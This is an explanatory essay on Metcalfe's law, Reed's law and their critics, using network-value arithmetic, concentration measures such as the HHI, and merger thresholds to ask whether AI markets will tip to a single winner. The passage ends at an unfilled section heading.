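# Metcalfe's law, its critics and the concentration of the AI market

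## What network effects and market concentration mean

Metcalfe's law is a rule of thumb that a communications network's value grows with the square of its number of users, so doubling the users quadruples the value. It is named after Robert Metcalfe, an engineer who co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of wiring computers together in an office. The computer scientist David Reed argued that value can grow much faster than the square in what he called group-forming networks, where users can easily set up groups of any size. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his co-author Benjamin Tilly argued that value grows more slowly than the square.

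This kind of reasoning now appears in forecasts about artificial intelligence. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a cycle in which a platform with more users collects more data, the data improve its algorithms, and the better algorithms attract more users. The paper adds in a footnote that several firms compete to supply AI services. *The Memory Wars* (2025), a paper on assistants that remember earlier conversations, goes further and predicts "a winner-take-all market dynamic", in which one firm ends up with nearly all the customers.

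The laws don't support that forecast by themselves. Each is a claim about how much a network is worth at a given size. Forecasting who will hold a market also requires knowing whether each user notices the extra value, what else users care about, whether they can use two products at once, and whether the users of an AI model form a network at all.

### How more users can make a product better

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, by the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1985), gives the example of the telephone, whose usefulness to a subscriber depends on how many other households and businesses have joined the network. This is a direct network effect, because users gain from being able to reach one another.

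An indirect network effect occurs when a product's popularity leads other firms to make more products that work with it, which makes it more useful to its buyers. The buyer of a personal computer may have no wish to contact other buyers, but still cares how many there are, because software firms write more programs for a machine that has sold well. Economists call such programs complements, products that make another product more useful. A product can also lose value when firms stop making complements for it. *Tipping the Balance*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, gives the example of the HD-DVD player, which became virtually worthless when one film studio after another abandoned the format.

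The size of a network depends on compatibility as well as sales. If one telephone company's subscribers can call another's, Katz and Shapiro count the two groups as a single network. This arrangement, called interconnection, lets a small firm's customers belong to a large network. Stereo record players were an extreme case. Any brand could play any record, so more players meant more records for everyone, and no manufacturer gained an edge from selling the most.

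Most forecasts about AI rely on a different mechanism, the data feedback loop, often called a data network effect. People's use of a product produces data, the data help the firm improve it, and the better product attracts more use. Users don't need to communicate with each other for this to work. In speech recognition, for example, when users correct a misheard word, the firm can learn from the correction, and the product then makes fewer mistakes with the next speaker who has the same accent.

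The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright warn in *Data-enabled learning* (2021) against treating the loop as an ordinary network effect. They argue that it is one only when the firm learns from some users how to serve others. A smart thermostat that learns one household's habits improves only for that household. The household then faces a switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time or stored information by changing supplier, but a new buyer gains nothing from the thermostats already sold. An assistant's memory of one person's conversations seems much more like the thermostat than the telephone. If so, *The Memory Wars* describes a reason for existing customers to stay, which is weaker than a reason for every new customer to join the largest firm.

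Even where learning does pass between users, people who want a good dictation program do not care about the other customers as such. A challenger can therefore partly make up for a small customer base with data from elsewhere or better algorithms, which a new telephone network cannot do. Hagiu and Wright cite speech recognition as a field where public datasets and advances in AI have removed most of the advantage that customer data once gave.

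Economies of scale differ from network effects because they concern the firm's costs. Training a leading AI model is expensive and answering one more question with it is cheap, so a firm with many customers can spread the training cost over more of them. This may favour large firms even if users gain nothing from one another. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, find both arguments among those who fear an AI monopoly. The argument from economies of scale rests on a comparison with railways, while the argument from network effects rests on a comparison with social media and is the only one related to Metcalfe's law.

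### Total value, value per user and revenue

"What a network is worth" can mean at least three things: its total value to all its users, its value per user (the total divided by the number of users), or its revenue, which is the part of the total that the firm collects. The laws are about total value, but a person choosing between two products cares about something closer to value per user, and company accounts show revenue.

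A network's value to its members can grow much faster than its revenue. Suppose a network has 1,000 members, each willing to pay at most $10 a month to belong. Its total value is $10,000 a month, or $10 per user. If the firm charges $4, its revenue is $4,000, and the members keep the remaining $6,000 as what economists call consumers' surplus. Now suppose membership doubles and Metcalfe's law holds exactly. Total value rises to $40,000, or $20 per user. But if competition holds the fee at $4, revenue rises only to $8,000. An analyst who looked only at revenue would wrongly conclude that value grows in proportion to the number of users.

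How much firms collect depends heavily on how many of them compete. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a consumer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is how much that person values the product itself, *y* is the number of users they expect the network to have, and *v*(*y*) is the value those users add. Production costs are zero, so revenue equals profit. If all firms together sell *z* units, consumers' surplus in equilibrium is *z*²/2, and each firm's profit is the square of its own sales. A single firm earns *z*², which is two thirds of the combined gain to consumers and firms. Four equal firms earn (*z*/4)² each, or *z*²/4 between them, which is one third. These fractions depend on the model's simple demand curve and are not estimates for any real market.

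The OECD's price index for language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to its June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*. In late 2024, INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises a paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, cited observers who thought that the leading laboratories were barely covering their variable costs. A product can evidently become much more valuable while its seller earns little on each sale. Falling prices don't necessarily mean that customers spend less. The OECD points out that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, use far more text per task, and providers charge by the amount of text.

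### Measuring concentration

A firm's market share is its percentage of all sales in a market, though the figure depends on what is counted. The number usually published for consumer services is monthly active users (MAU), the people who used a service at least once in a month. Someone who uses two firms' assistants is counted by both, so a large MAU figure does not show that a firm's users use only its service.

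The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) condenses all the shares in a market into one number. It is the sum of their squares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

where each *s* is one firm's share in percent. Take an invented market in which three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 percent. The index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives the largest firm the most weight, and here the leader alone contributes about two thirds of the total. A market of many tiny firms scores near zero, and a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000.

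The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classes an American market that scores above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". Five equal firms exceed that threshold with a score of 2,000, but six score only 1,667. The guideline is part of the Merger Guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued together in 2023. Older texts may use 2,500, which was the threshold for presuming a merger illegal in the 2010 guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff in *Merger Guidelines* (2025) that the 2023 version remained in effect after that year's change of administration. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), from ACT, a trade association of app developers, confirms this.

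The agencies use the threshold to judge mergers, and a firm breaks no rule merely by operating in a market above it. They presume harm when a merger leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. If the two smaller firms in the invented market merged, the index would rise by 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points, to 5,000.

A high index also doesn't imply a single winner. Four equal firms score 2,500, well over the threshold, even though none of them leads. A market where one firm has a 90% share and two others have 5% each scores 8,150. Someone who predicts that AI will be concentrated may mean either kind of market, and evidence that only a few firms can compete does little to show that all but one of them will lose.

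In a winner-take-all market, one firm ends up with nearly all the customers. Tipping is the process that leads to this outcome, in which a small lead in users keeps growing. Network effects make tipping possible but not certain. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the same costs and preferences can support one firm or several, depending on which firms consumers expect to be large.

A dominant firm's size alone does not show how much network effects contributed to its position, because something else, such as lower costs or a better product, may explain it. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* therefore defines tipping as the extra dominance that indirect network effects cause. It measures tipping by comparing a market's expected concentration with the concentration that a model predicts for the same market without those effects.

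### The markets inside "the AI market"

The OECD divides the AI market into five layers: chips, cloud computing, data, foundation models (the large general models on which other products run) and applications. Forecasters often treat these layers as one market. To assess whether there will be a single winner, it is enough to distinguish three markets.

| Market | What customers buy | Sources of concentration that the OECD lists for this layer |
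|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | Processors, or rented time in a data centre | High fixed costs, economies of scale, switching costs |
| Model access for businesses | Requests to a model, with payment by use | Data feedback loops, high fixed costs, economies of scale, reputation |
| Consumer assistants | A chat service, free or by subscription | Network effects, switching costs, default settings, bundling with existing products |

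The OECD's table of risks lists network effects only for applications, a layer that includes business software as well as consumer assistants. Its entry for chips mentions existing software ecosystems, which work much like the personal computer's library of programs. The most striking market shares are in chips and cloud computing. The same brief gives NVIDIA 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main AI chips, in 2023, and the three largest cloud firms 74 percent of theirs. Those shares are weak evidence about whether one assistant will displace the rest, because the assistant market has different sellers, buyers and barriers to entry.

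Business customers buy from a model provider, a firm that trains AI models and sells or gives access to them. They usually connect through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes growing use of gateways, software that can send a customer's requests to any of several providers. The paper also holds that many large customers still depend on one provider because they have built their tools and stored their data around it. Some businesses can do without a provider's service by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

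The layers do affect one another. *The Inference Bottleneck* studies a provider that sells model access to app developers while competing with them through its own app, and so may have reason to serve them badly. Goldstein and Salib limit their analysis to general-purpose models and acknowledge that this leaves out the effects of one firm operating at several layers. That limit seems reasonable for the sake of clarity, as long as readers don't apply conclusions about models to chips.

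### From a law to a single winner

Any of the laws supports the forecast that one firm will take an AI market only if five statements are all true.

1. **The law holds.** The total value of real networks must grow with the number of users roughly as the formula has it, and at the sizes that matter.
2. **The larger network is better for each user.** Total value has to grow faster than the number of users. If it only keeps pace, as with loaves of bread, no buyer gains from the others. An average can mislead here too, since a person who telephones only family gains little from the millionth subscriber.
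3. **That advantage outweighs other reasons for choosing.** Users also have taste differences, reasons for preferring one product that have nothing to do with how many others use it. Goldstein and Salib observe that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all exist despite Facebook's enormous user base.
4. **Users cannot easily combine or connect networks.** Using several competing products at once is called multi-homing. Where it is cheap, a customer can join the largest network without leaving the others. Interconnection has a similar result, because users of a small network can then reach those of a large one.
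5. **AI products are networks of this kind.** Someone who asks an assistant to shorten a letter is not contacting its other users, so any gain from their presence has to arrive by some other route.

A conclusion that depends on five plausible statements can still be doubtful. Someone who gives each statement an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about a 33 percent chance.

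If the argument from network value fails at any point, one firm might still win for other reasons. According to INET's summary, network effects are less pronounced for AI models than for social media, but the market could still tip. Besides data feedback loops and customers' reluctance to switch, it describes an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a leading laboratory uses its own AI to build the next system faster than its rivals can. That could happen even if users gained nothing from each other's presence.

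## How Metcalfe's law and Reed's law count value

The simplest rule for the value of a network comes from broadcasting. Under Sarnoff's law, a broadcast network's value is proportional to the number of its viewers. The Television Academy credits the rule to David Sarnoff, who led the Radio Corporation of America in various posts until 1970. A viewer gets the same programme however many other people are watching, so value per viewer stays constant and there is no network effect.

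Telephones and computer networks are different because their users can reach one another. Suppose a network has *N* users. Each can connect with *N* − 1 others, which makes *N*(*N* − 1) connections in all, but this counts every pair twice, once from each end. The number of pairs is therefore

*N*(*N* − 1)/2

Five users make 10 pairs, and ten users make 45. Metcalfe's law follows if every pair is worth the same amount, because total value is then proportional to the number of pairs. That number is very close to half of *N*² for all but the smallest networks. Doubling a network from 1,000 to 2,000 users raises the number of pairs from 499,500 to 1,999,000, almost exactly four times as many.

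Value per user grows too. Someone who could reach 999 people can now reach 1,999, so membership is worth about twice as much. But the doubling depends on the assumption that a link to the two-thousandth user is worth as much as a link to the second.

### A slide for selling Ethernet

Metcalfe arrived at the law while trying to sell equipment, as he told Len Shustek in *Oral History of Robert Metcalfe* (2007), an interview for the Computer History Museum. In the early 1980s his company, 3Com, sold cards that connected personal computers to an Ethernet network, at about $1,000 per computer. Its sales staff had previously sold minicomputers for around $30,000 each, so they tried to sell networks of 30 computers for the same amount. Hardly anyone would spend that much on something they had never heard of. 3Com switched to a $3,000 trial kit that linked three computers, and orders came within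 a week. Customers then reported that the kit worked as promised but wasn't very useful.

Metcalfe responded with a graph of dollars against the number of computers. Cost rose in a straight line, by $1,000 per computer. Value rose as *N*(*N* − 1), a curve that started below the cost line, crossed it and kept rising faster. He called the crossing point the critical mass. He didn't know where it was, but he was fairly sure it was above three computers. According to Computer Weekly's *How Ethernet became the world’s networking standard*, he gave a copy of the slide to each of his six salespeople, who told customers that the remedy was to buy more of 3Com's products. Customers bought networks of 30 and found them useful, partly because email is more interesting when it reaches a whole group.

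The slide's date is uncertain. Metcalfe dated it to about 1980 in a 2006 blog post, *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*. The version with the $1,000 line is probably a little later, because the same post gives the price of a 3Com card as $5,000 in 1980 and $1,000 in 1982. Silicon Hills News also reports that 3Com shipped its Ethernet product for the IBM personal computer in September 1982.

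The writer George Gilder named the law in 1993. His *Metcalf's Law and Legacy* already stated it much more generally, claiming that connecting *n* machines of any kind, "whether computers, phones or even cars", yields *n* squared in potential value. Al Gore and Bill Clinton both cited the law in speeches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, and founders of internet companies cited it in their business plans as a reason to invest. Metcalfe regarded it as a concept more than a measurement. He admitted to Shustek that he had never really defined value, and said that nobody, himself included, had yet tried to fit the curve to data.

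3Com's sales are weak evidence that a network's value grows specifically with the square of its size. Many other curves also start below the cost line and cross it later, and any of them would have justified the slide's advice to buy a bigger network. AI customers also face a different decision from 3Com's customers, who were usually organisations buying whole networks for their own staff. Such an organisation paid for every connection and received all the benefit, so it was right to compare total value with total cost. Someone who subscribes to an AI assistant is buying access for one person.

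### Critical mass

The 2006 post turns the slide into algebra. Let *C* be the cost of connecting one user and *A* the value of one connection. A network of *N* users costs *C* × *N* and is worth *A* × *N*², so it breaks even when

*C* × *N* = *A* × *N*²

Dividing both sides by *A* × *N* gives the critical mass:

*N* = *C*/*A*

If *C* is the 1982 price of $1,000 and each connection is worth $50, the critical mass is 1,000/50 = 20 users. A three-user kit costs $3,000 and is worth only $450, which would explain the complaints. At 20 users, cost and value are both $20,000, and at 30 users the network costs $30,000 and is worth $45,000. (The more exact count, *N*(*N* − 1), moves the break-even point to 21.) At the 1980 price of $5,000, the network would have needed 100 users to break even.

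Metcalfe was most interested in what happens as connections get cheaper. He assumed that *C* halves every two years as computer chips improve, which would halve the critical mass too. He also thought that *A* had risen, because people could do far more online in 2006 than share a printer. Both changes make smaller networks worth having, so he concluded that many more social networks would become viable, each built around a shared interest. This is nearly the opposite of a winner-take-all forecast. Metcalfe used his formula to explain how a small network can survive, and it doesn't cover large networks driving out small ones.

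Metcalfe wrote the post to defend the law against Odlyzko, Tilly and their co-author Bob Briscoe, who had argued that value grows only as *N* log *N*. But he conceded that the law applies mostly to smaller networks approaching critical mass. He also allowed that *A* might fall as a network grows, and might eventually fall fast enough to outweigh *N*². His examples were too much email and too many search results.

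How much this matters depends on how fast *A* falls. The earlier network of 20 users was worth $20,000, with each connection worth $50. If it grows to 40 users and *A* drops by half, to $25, total value doubles to 25 × 40² = $40,000. Value per user is still $1,000, so the network in effect follows Sarnoff's law. If *A* instead drops to a quarter, $12.50, total value stays at $20,000 and value per user falls to $500.

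Metcalfe also had doubts about very large networks, and told Shustek that probably no one has anything to say to the last five billion people on Earth. He suspected that smaller networks forming inside a large one might make up for the lost value, so that the combined value would still grow with the square of the number of users, but he offered no calculation. His endorsement of the law therefore applies much better to office networks than to a consumer service with many millions of users.

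### Reed's law and the number of groups

Users can form larger groups as well as pairs. Reed (1999), in *That Sneaky Exponential*, pointed to mailing lists, chat rooms and online auctions, where any number of people can gather around a common interest. He argued that the value of such group-forming networks depends on how many different groups are possible.

To count the groups, go through the users one at a time and decide whether each is in or out. There are two choices for every user, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 and so on, or 2ᴺ, possible combinations. One of these is empty and *N* of them contain only one person. Removing them leaves

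2ᴺ − *N* − 1

groups of two or more. Ana, Ben and Cleo can form 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 groups, namely three pairs and the full trio. If Dev joins them, the number rises to 11.

| Users | Possible pairs | Possible groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,793 |

Tripling the number of users from 10 to 30 multiplies the pairs by nearly ten and the groups by about a million. The number of groups grows exponentially. Each new user roughly doubles it, because every existing group can now exist with or without the newcomer. Metcalfe's total grows far more slowly, with the square of the number of users, so the whole network has to double for the total to quadruple. Writers often call this growth exponential anyway, as Computer Weekly does in describing the 1980s slide.

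Kevin Kelly's *Increasing Returns* (1998), published before Reed's essay, credits the journalist John Browning with observing that groups make a network's value grow faster than the square of the number of members. Reed worked out the formula and its consequences, and named the law after himself in *The Law of the Pack* (2001), an article for *Harvard Business Review*. There he rounds the number of groups to 2ᴺ, which makes little difference except in tiny networks.

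Reed didn't think that groups were the only source of value. A sceptic had told him that people mostly use the telephone for a few services, such as the weather forecast and the emergency number, and to call a small, fixed set of friends and relatives. None of that becomes more valuable to a subscriber when strangers join. Reed accepted the point and wrote the total as a sum:

*aN* + *bN*² + *c*2ᴺ

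The first term is the value of services to individual users, the second is the value that comes from pairs of users, and the third is the value that comes from groups. In Reed's account, America Online, then a large internet provider, supplied all three through news for individuals, messages between pairs, and chat rooms for groups. He argued that if *c* is greater than zero, however small, the third term must dominate in a large enough network.

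Some invented numbers show how quickly this happens. Let *a* be $100, *b* $1 and *c* a millionth of a dollar. With 20 users, services to individuals are worth $2,000, pairs $400 and groups about $1. With 30 users, the three figures are $3,000, $900 and $1,074. At 32 users, groups are worth more than the other two combined, and at 40 they are worth about $1.1 million out of a total of $1.105 million.

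The mathematics is correct, but it requires *c* to stay the same as the network grows. Reed assumed this when he wrote that the value of any one possible transaction doesn't depend strongly on the number of participants. With the same numbers, the groups in a network of 100 people would be worth more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) dollars, which is more than any hundred people could pay. So either the average possible group becomes worth much less as the network grows, as Odlyzko and Tilly argue, or "value" here means something that no one could spend.

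### What users can pay

Reed recognised the problem of payment in his 1999 essay, which includes a limit that he left out of the better-known article of 2001. Users have limited money and attention, and the total supply of both grows in proportion to *N*. As the possible transactions multiply, their prices fall until the transactions absorb all the available money and attention.

Suppose each user can spend $50 a month online. Ten users have $500 between them and can form 1,013 groups, so they could pay at most about 49 cents per possible group. Doubling the users to twenty doubles the money to $1,000 but raises the number of possible groups about a thousandfold, to more than a million, so they could pay at most about a tenth of a cent for each.

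Attention runs out just as fast. In a network of 30 people, each person belongs to 536,870,911 possible groups. Giving each group one second would take a person 17 years without sleep.

In Reed's account, news services, private messages and groups compete for the same limited budget of money and time. He therefore expected groups to take a larger share from private messages and broadcast content as networks grew. He may be right about that shift even if nothing in the market grows exponentially. But his law fails as a prediction of revenue under his own assumption of a limited budget, because if every user has the same budget, a network with twice as many users can collect at most twice as much. The same limit applies to total value if that means the most that users would be willing to pay. In that case, neither Reed's exponential growth nor Metcalfe's quadratic growth could continue indefinitely.

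### Possible links and used links

Both formulas count all the links that users could make, including those they never make. If a telephone company has 1,000 subscribers and each regularly talks to ten others, only 5,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs talk regularly. If the company doubles in size and the new subscribers have the same habits, the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples to 1,999,000, while the number of pairs who talk doubles to 10,000. Metcalfe's formula bases value on the number of possible pairs. If value comes mainly from conversations that people actually have, it grows in proportion to the number of subscribers, as in Sarnoff's law.

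Reed counted possible links on purpose. He gave the example of a telephone that can call only the emergency number. People buy one even though they hope never to use it, so a link can have value as an option. That seems right for an emergency number, because the buyer knows what the call would be for, but it is much harder to believe for a link to a random stranger. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* observes that the average American caller would gain little if every person in India and China got a phone. Counting possible links also treats senders of junk email as a gain for everyone on the network, although the article points out that such users make a network worse for others.

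Neither formula has a term for a rival network either, since each contains only one *N*. Applying Metcalfe's law separately to networks of 60 and 40 users gives values of 3,600 and 1,600 units, or 60 and 40 units per user. A newcomer who cared only about the number of possible links would pick the larger network. But the calculation leaves out what each network charges, which of them the newcomer's friends use, and whether joining one prevents anyone from joining the other.

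When Reed did consider two networks together, he was interested in what they would gain by connecting. Two networks with *M* and *N* users are worth *M*² + *N*² apart under Metcalfe's law. Joined, they are worth

(*M* + *N*)² = *M*² + *N*² + 2*MN*

Under Metcalfe's law, two networks of ten users each are worth 200 units separately and 400 together. Under Reed's rounded formula, the total rises from 2,048 to more than a million. Reed saw this as an enormous incentive to link networks, and he expected both mergers and partnerships to profit from the increase.

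Merging two networks leaves one firm, while connecting them lets both firms go on competing for customers. Metcalfe's law and Reed's law give the same total value in both cases, because they depend only on how many users can reach one another.

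## Odlyzko and Tilly's objection, and the replies to it

Metcalfe's law treats every possible link as equally valuable, and Reed's law does the same for every possible group. Odlyzko and Tilly disputed that assumption in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (2005). They proposed that the value of a general communications network grows in proportion to *N* log *N*, faster than Sarnoff's law predicts but much more slowly than Metcalfe's does. A year later, they and the network engineer Bob Briscoe made the case to a wider audience in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

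Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly called the law "dangerously influential" in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006). They believed it had given entrepreneurs and investors in the internet boom a reason to chase growth and neglect profit.

Odlyzko and Tilly's basic objection is that some links are worth more than others. Most of the possible links in a large network go unused, as Briscoe and colleagues point out, so there is no reason to value them all equally.

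The three authors acknowledged that many people, including Metcalfe, had said this before them. *Moore's Law, Metcalfe's Law, and the Theory of Optimal Interoperability* (Yoo, 2015) cites the economist Jeffrey Rohlfs, who made the related point in 2001 that if the people who value a network most join first, later users add less than early ones did. Odlyzko and Tilly added a formula to these earlier arguments.

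### From unequal links to *N* log *N*

To get a formula, Odlyzko and Tilly had to say how quickly the value of a person's contacts falls from the most valued to the least. They used Zipf's law, a rule of thumb from counting words. In a large body of text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and the *k*-th about 1/*k* as often.

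Briscoe and colleagues applied the rule to an email inbox. Rank your correspondents by how many messages they send you, and let the first be worth 1. The second is then worth 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on down to the last of the other *N* − 1 members. The network's value to you is the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* − 1)

which is very close to log *N* + 0.58. Here log means the natural logarithm, which rises by about 2.3 each time *N* is multiplied by ten. All *N* members get a similar value, so the total grows roughly as *N* log *N*.

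| | 1,000 users | 1,000,000 users | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per user if the *k*-th contact is worth 1/*k* | 7.48 | 14.39 | 1.9 times |
| Total value on that assumption | 7,484 | 14.4 million | 1,923 times |
| Total value if every contact is worth 1 (Metcalfe) | 999,000 | 1 trillion | 1 million times |

Under Sarnoff's law, the total would grow 1,000 times, so on this scale *N* log *N* is far closer to Sarnoff's law than to Metcalfe's. Someone who moves from the small network to the large one gains 999,000 contacts, but the value they get from the network doesn't quite double.

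According to Yoo, however, Metcalfe replied that a bigger network is always better under his critics' formula too, since the value per user never stops rising. Doubling a network of a million users would raise the value per user by 0.69 from 14.39, or about 5 percent, while Metcalfe's law would raise it by 100 percent.

The 1/*k* rule is open to doubt. The number of messages is a rough guide to a contact's worth, since a lawyer who writes once a year may matter more than a colleague who writes every day. The logarithm also depends on this particular rate of decline. If the *k*-th contact were worth 1/*k*², each member's sum would never exceed 1.65 however large the network became, and total value would grow only in proportion to *N*. If the worth fell more slowly, as 1/√*k*, total value would grow roughly as *N* to the power 1.5.

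For personal conversation, 1/*k* probably overstates the value of low-ranked contacts. In the network of a million, it has contacts ranked below the thousandth supplying 48 percent of each user's value. Yoo cites research in which the average American telephoned only five people more than once in a month, and the average Facebook user exchanged personal messages with at most six. He also cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that a person can maintain about 150 close relationships. If contacts after the 150th were worth nothing, each user would get 5.59 units whether the network had a thousand users or a million, so its total value would grow in proportion to the number of users, as in Sarnoff's law. The 1/*k* rate might better fit a marketplace or a professional directory, where people go to find strangers.

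### The order in which people join

The inbox calculation also assumes that a member's top contact is worth 1 at every network size, as though each member's favourite correspondent had joined at the start and growth added only contacts the member values less. In a young network, the favourite correspondent may well not have joined yet.

An older argument for the square depends on this. Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who refereed the IEEE Spectrum article, published his criticisms in a blog post, *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law* (2006). In a comment there, a reader who signed as "rjh" recalled that a Professor Staelin of MIT, when planning a business satellite service, defined value as the chance that a subscriber can reach whichever organisation it wants to reach, multiplied by the number of subscribers. If *N* of *P* possible customers have subscribed, and subscribers are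 no likelier than anyone else to be the ones wanted, the chance is *N*/*P* and the value is *N*²/*P*, which grows with the square of *N*.

Unequal links do not change this result. In a town of 1,000 people where everyone's *k*-th favourite contact is worth 1/*k*, being connected to everyone else would be worth 7.48 units to each person. If 100 people chosen at random are connected, each can reach about a tenth of the others and gets, on average, about a tenth of that value, so the whole network is worth about 74. If 200 are connected at random, each gets about a fifth, and the total is about 298. Doubling the membership roughly quadruples the value, as Metcalfe's law predicts, because a newcomer is as likely to be someone's best friend as a distant acquaintance.

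According to the same comment, others quickly objected to Staelin's definition, pointing out that relationships cluster and that people tend to subscribe where their contacts already are. The more strongly they do so, the closer a network comes to the case that Odlyzko and Tilly described. So Zipf's law by itself refutes Metcalfe's law only for a network that already contains most of the people its members care about. There, the square badly overstates the value of further growth. A network that is still missing many of those people can grow in value much faster than *N* log *N* for a while.

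### The argument against Reed's law

Reed's law says that a network's value is proportional to 2ᴺ, so each new user doubles it and ten new users multiply it by 1,024. A network of 50,010 people would then be worth about a thousand times as much as one of 50,000, which Briscoe and colleagues dismissed as impossible. Unlike their objection to Metcalfe's law, this argument doesn't depend on how contacts differ in value.

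They added that a single newcomer would eventually raise the network's value by as much as the whole world economy. Suppose the world economy is worth $100 trillion a year and a network is worth $100,000 a year. If each new user doubled the network's value, thirty more would take it to $107 trillion. The last of the thirty would account for half of this, though nobody could identify what that person had contributed.

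Reed's allowance for a tiny value per group doesn't remove the absurd result. Each new user doubles the total, so making each group worth a million times less postpones that result by only about 20 users. Preventing it would require the value per group to keep falling as the network grew, and the formula would then no longer predict anything. Briscoe and colleagues did accept Reed's underlying idea that people gain from forming groups, and noted that he knew his law had limits.

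Yoo uses the same argument against Metcalfe's law, where it is much weaker. If a network's value grows with the square of its users, ten newcomers raise the value of a network of 50,000 by 0.04 percent. The network would have to grow to about 1.6 billion users to multiply its value a billion times. If each link is worth little enough, the total stays reasonable at any size that the human population allows, so the case against Metcalfe has to depend on how much links are worth.

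### Whether two networks should connect

Odlyzko and Tilly also tested the formulas against the behaviour of network companies. Internet carriers often dispute the terms of peering, in which they exchange traffic directly with each other, usually without payment. Briscoe and colleagues argued that such disputes would make no sense under Metcalfe's law.

Under Metcalfe's law, connecting networks of *M* and *N* users adds 2*MN* to their combined value. Each network gains half of this, because *M* users gain *N* contacts each and *N* users gain *M* contacts each. If one network has 1 million users and the other has 8 million, each gains 8 trillion units of value. Both operators should therefore be eager to connect, and neither should have to pay the other.

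Under *N* log *N* the gains are

*M* log((*M* + *N*)/*M*) for the first network, and

*N* log((*M* + *N*)/*N*) for the second.

The smaller network's 1 million users join a network of 9 million, so each gains log 9, or about 2.20 units, and together they gain 2.2 million. The larger network's 8 million users each gain log(9/8), or about 0.12, and together they gain 0.94 million. The smaller network's total gain is more than twice as large. Briscoe and colleagues say that in practice only companies of similar size are keen to interconnect, and that a larger company usually wants compensation from a smaller one. They took this as support for their formula.

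Odlyzko and Tilly made a similar argument about mergers. Under Metcalfe's law, two networks of a million users each would double their combined value by joining, which makes it hard to explain why so many networks stayed apart for years. Under *N* log *N*, the combined value rises by only about 5 percent, a gain that a disagreement over price or control could easily outweigh.

In *Metcalfe's Law: Not so Wrong After All* (2014), the economist Leo Van Hove defended the law against the argument about unequal networks. Under the law, both networks gain the same total value from connecting, but the smaller one gains more per member. In the example, each user of the smaller network goes from 1 million contacts to 9 million, while each user of the larger goes from 8 million to 9 million. The larger network also loses its advantage with new customers, who could reach eight times as many people by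 joining it before the connection but can reach the same people through either network afterwards.

A large network may therefore do better by refusing to connect. If it connects and nobody changes supplier, the total value to its own members rises from 64 trillion units to 72 trillion. If it refuses and about 490,000 of the smaller network's million users switch to it, the total also passes 72 trillion. If all of them switch, the total reaches 81 trillion, and the firm has no rival left to hold down its prices. Refusing is risky but can be rational, and so can asking a small network to pay for connection.

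Van Hove's reply seems right. A large network operator's reluctance to connect is compatible with both formulas, so it can't be used to choose between them. But the reply doesn't show that links are equally valuable, so the original objection to Metcalfe's law is as strong as before.

*The Opposite of Metcalfe's Law*, Templeton's posted comments on a draft of the article, contains an example that also suggests caution about inferring a network's value from how companies behave. By 2006 separate email networks had disappeared, and anyone with an address could write to anyone else. Instant messaging still consisted mostly of separate services, of which America Online's was the largest. Both carried short written messages between pairs of people, so it is hard to believe that one followed Metcalfe's law and the other didn't. The difference probably had more to do with who controlled each system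 and what they stood to lose by opening it.

### Networks that lose value as they grow

Under all the formulas so far, a larger network is worth more in total. Templeton agreed with the critics that Metcalfe's law was "wildly overoptimistic" but thought they had missed a more dramatic failure. He argued that the value of mailing lists and online discussion groups can fall as membership rises.

Part of the cause is noise, such as junk messages and quarrels. Templeton wrote that a small group can hold a useful discussion of abortion or war but a large one can't. He suggested that the chance of a quarrel might rise with the square of the number of members, since any pair can start one. This is the same count of links that Metcalfe used, except that each link is treated as a possible source of trouble.

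Good messages can also become a burden. If 1,000 members each post one message a day, and a message takes a minute to read, keeping up takes nearly 17 hours a day. Nobody can use 500 well-reasoned opinions on the same question, even if they all differ, which is unlikely.

Templeton's strongest example is a forum where people ask for help. At first, every new member makes an answer more likely and also brings questions, so the forum's value could grow with the square of its size. But members' knowledge overlaps. Suppose each reader has a 1 percent chance of knowing the answer to a question. Going from 10 readers to 20 nearly doubles the chance that someone knows it, from about 10 percent to 18 percent. Going from 500 to 1,000 raises it only from 99.3 percent to almost 100. From then on, each member gains practically nothing from further growth, and total value can increase only because more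 people are asking. If experts get tired of all the questions and leave, total value may even fall.

Moderators and filters can delay the decline. In the discussion under his blog post, Templeton argued that they also change the nature of the network. Once a system chooses the tiny fraction of messages each person sees, he argued, the network resembles a magazine's letters page, which doesn't get worse as the readership grows but doesn't get much better either. When a reader asked whether telephone networks suffered from the same overload, he accepted that only some networks do.

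That concession limits the argument to networks where members have to share one another's messages. Templeton showed that the value of these networks can stop growing, or fall. A telephone subscriber doesn't hear other people's calls, so a million more subscribers may do no harm. He concluded that no single law covers all networks, because value depends on what a network is for, who joins it and what tools it has for handling excess messages. His conclusion is a better guide than *N*² or *N* log *N* to a kind of product nobody has yet measured.

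### The demand for data

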